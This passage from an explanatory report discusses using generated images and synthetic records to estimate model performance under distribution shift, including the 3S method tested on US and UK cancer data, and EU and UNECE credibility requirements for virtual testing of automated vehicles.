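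Generated pictures can still help if they are used to compute the prediction g rather than to replace the real photographs. Suppose a team has clear-weather photographs of 5,000 streets where its cars will drive. It picks 200 of the streets at random and photographs them again in snow. It also edits snow into all 5,000 clear photographs and tests the model on both the edited pictures and the real snow photographs. For each street, g is the score on the edited picture, and Z is the score on the real snow photograph, if there is one. Both samples come from the same 5,000 streets, so the estimate is unbiased for the snow conditions the team photographed, no matter how unrealistic the edited snow is.

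How much this helps depends on how well the two scores agree from street to street. With the best λ, a correlation of 0.4 across streets would narrow the interval by about 8 percent, and a correlation of 0.8 by about 38 percent. The driving studies measured correlations across models, which could be high even if the generated scenes were poor at predicting which streets a model handles badly.

### 3S: estimating a shift from known proportions

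Sometimes a developer has only a general description of the target population and no data from it. For example, a hospital abroad may publish its patients' ages but not their records. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) present 3S, a method for estimating a model's performance in such cases. It is mainly for tabular data, such as medical records, rather than images.

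3S trains a generator on the available real test data to complete partial records, for example by producing a diagnosis and test results for a patient of a given age and sex. To simulate a shift, the developer draws ages and sexes in the proportions expected at the new site, has the generator fill in the rest, and tests the model on the generated records.

The method assumes that only those proportions change. Write c for the properties whose distribution shifts and "rest" for everything else in the record, including the outcome. The new distribution is then

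p_new(rest, c) = p(rest | c) · p_new(c)

with p(rest | c) the same as before. In a simple invented case, a model is right for 90 percent of patients under 60 and 70 percent of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 30 to 60 percent, its accuracy should fall from 84 to 78 percent. But if older patients at the new hospital also get different treatment, the 70 percent may no longer apply, and neither will the estimate.

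Van Breugel and colleagues tested 3S on two cancer datasets with the same columns, one from the US and one from the UK. They trained both the generator and the models being evaluated on US patients. They then gave 3S the distributions of some of the properties in the UK data, and it estimated how accurate each model would be on UK patients.

| Method | Average error in estimated UK accuracy |
|---|---|
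| 3S | 2.3 points |
| Resample American patients to match the UK | 18.0 points |
| Difference of confidences, with unlabelled UK records | 20.1 points |
| Use American accuracy unchanged | 25.8 points |

3S was also the only method in the ranking comparison that put the models in the same order as the real UK data. This result is strong because the check used real patients from another country. The estimates also improved as the researchers supplied more properties of the UK patients, which we would expect if the method's main assumption roughly holds.

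Difference of confidences, the method of Guillory and colleagues, did surprisingly poorly given that it was given complete UK records except for their outcomes. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that methods based on a model's probabilities work poorly for the non-neural models common with tabular data. That can explain only part of the result, since the method was also off by 11.6 points for the one neural network in the table, compared with 0.9 for 3S.

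3S also produces an interval that reflects some of the generator's own errors. It trains several generators from different random starting points, tests the model on data from each, and uses the spread of the results. With five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than intervals from resampling the real test data and contained the true value more often. However, this experiment concerned small groups within the original population. If p(rest | c) is different at the new site, all the generators will probably be wrong in the same direction, and the spread won't show it.

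The assumption is harder to satisfy for images of snow. The American data presumably included patients of most ages found in the UK, so the generator mainly had to produce familiar kinds of patient in new proportions. A set of fair-weather street photographs has no snowy images to reweight, so a text-to-image model has to add snow based on what it learned from web pictures. The streets in those pictures may not look like the developer's streets in snow. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the assumptions need the most care when the shift is large or the training data describe the shifted distribution poorly.

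### Why safety needs more than accuracy

Even a precise estimate of a model's accuracy in snow wouldn't show that a car using it is safe in snow. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may do no harm if the model detects her in the next, but missing her in every frame for two seconds may kill her. Two models with the same accuracy per frame can therefore have very different accident rates. Those rates also depend on the car's brakes, its speed and how often it snows.

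The required error rates are also very low. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. A generator could supply 300,000 pictures in a few weeks, but its own mistakes would far outnumber the system's failures. Wiles and colleagues estimated that Imagen produced the wrong object 1.45 percent of the time, which is more than a thousand times the failure rate being tested. Nobody could tell from the score whether the system or the generator had caused the failures.

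### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Regulators of driverless cars do accept virtual tests as part of the evidence, but they first ask the manufacturer to show that the tests are credible. The EU rules are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They cover approval of a vehicle type before sale and require an assessment of five properties of a simulation:

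- capability, meaning what the simulation can do and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy in reproducing real data
- correctness of its data and algorithms
- usability, including the training its users need
- fitness for the driving system and the conditions in which it will operate

The manufacturer must compare the simulation with the real world, using measures such as detection rates, vehicle positions or the moment braking starts. It must set a threshold for agreement, justify it for the purpose of the test and show that the simulation meets it. The regulation does not set a single threshold for all simulations.

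The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, parameters and structure, and how much this affects the results. Depending on the size of the effect, it must add safety margins. This covers much more than the usual confidence interval for a generated test set, because structural uncertainty includes the possibility that simulated snow behaves unlike real snow. One suggested way to measure structural uncertainty is to compare different modelling approaches. For image tests, that could mean generating the same scenes with two unrelated generators, although both might share a flaw.

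The approval authority reviews this evidence and may run physical tests of the complete simulation tool. Its assessment sets the limits within which the manufacturer may use the tool. The manufacturer must store every version of the tool that produced certification data, and random simulations must be exactly repeatable. A team using a diffusion model would therefore have to keep the model's weights, prompts and random seeds.

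The hardest requirement for an image generator to meet may be coverage, which means that the validation scenarios must be sufficient to show that the simulation performs the same way outside them. The weak fog result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that this could be hard to show. The regulator also asks how closely the simulation reproduces the behaviour of one particular vehicle, which correlations across 40 segmenters do not measure.

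The EU credibility rules are still in place in 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation in March. It made it possible to approve cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, up from 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, and added test scenarios for that use.

In June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved similar rules, the first global ones for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria, and manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

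The rules exist in two legal forms because some countries belong to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval, while others, including the US and China, belong only to a looser one from 1998. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM reported that they would do so in roughly one month, but the secretary of the responsible working group expected January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The two dates may refer to different agreements.

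According to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft version for the 1998 agreement required a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, but set no numerical performance thresholds. Sidley notes that adoption would not automatically change US law and thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

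Regulators are still working out how far virtual tests could replace physical ones. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports on a UN workshop on virtual tests as an optional alternative. The workshop's unresolved issues included levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins. A manufacturer would have to settle all of these before a synthetic score could replace a road test.

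Under the EU rules, checking also continues after approval. The manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay and send the approval authority a yearly report showing that the system's performance on the road is consistent with what the manufacturer established before the vehicle went on sale. If a car that did well in simulated snow has repeated trouble in real snow, the manufacturer must report the discrepancy and explain its response.
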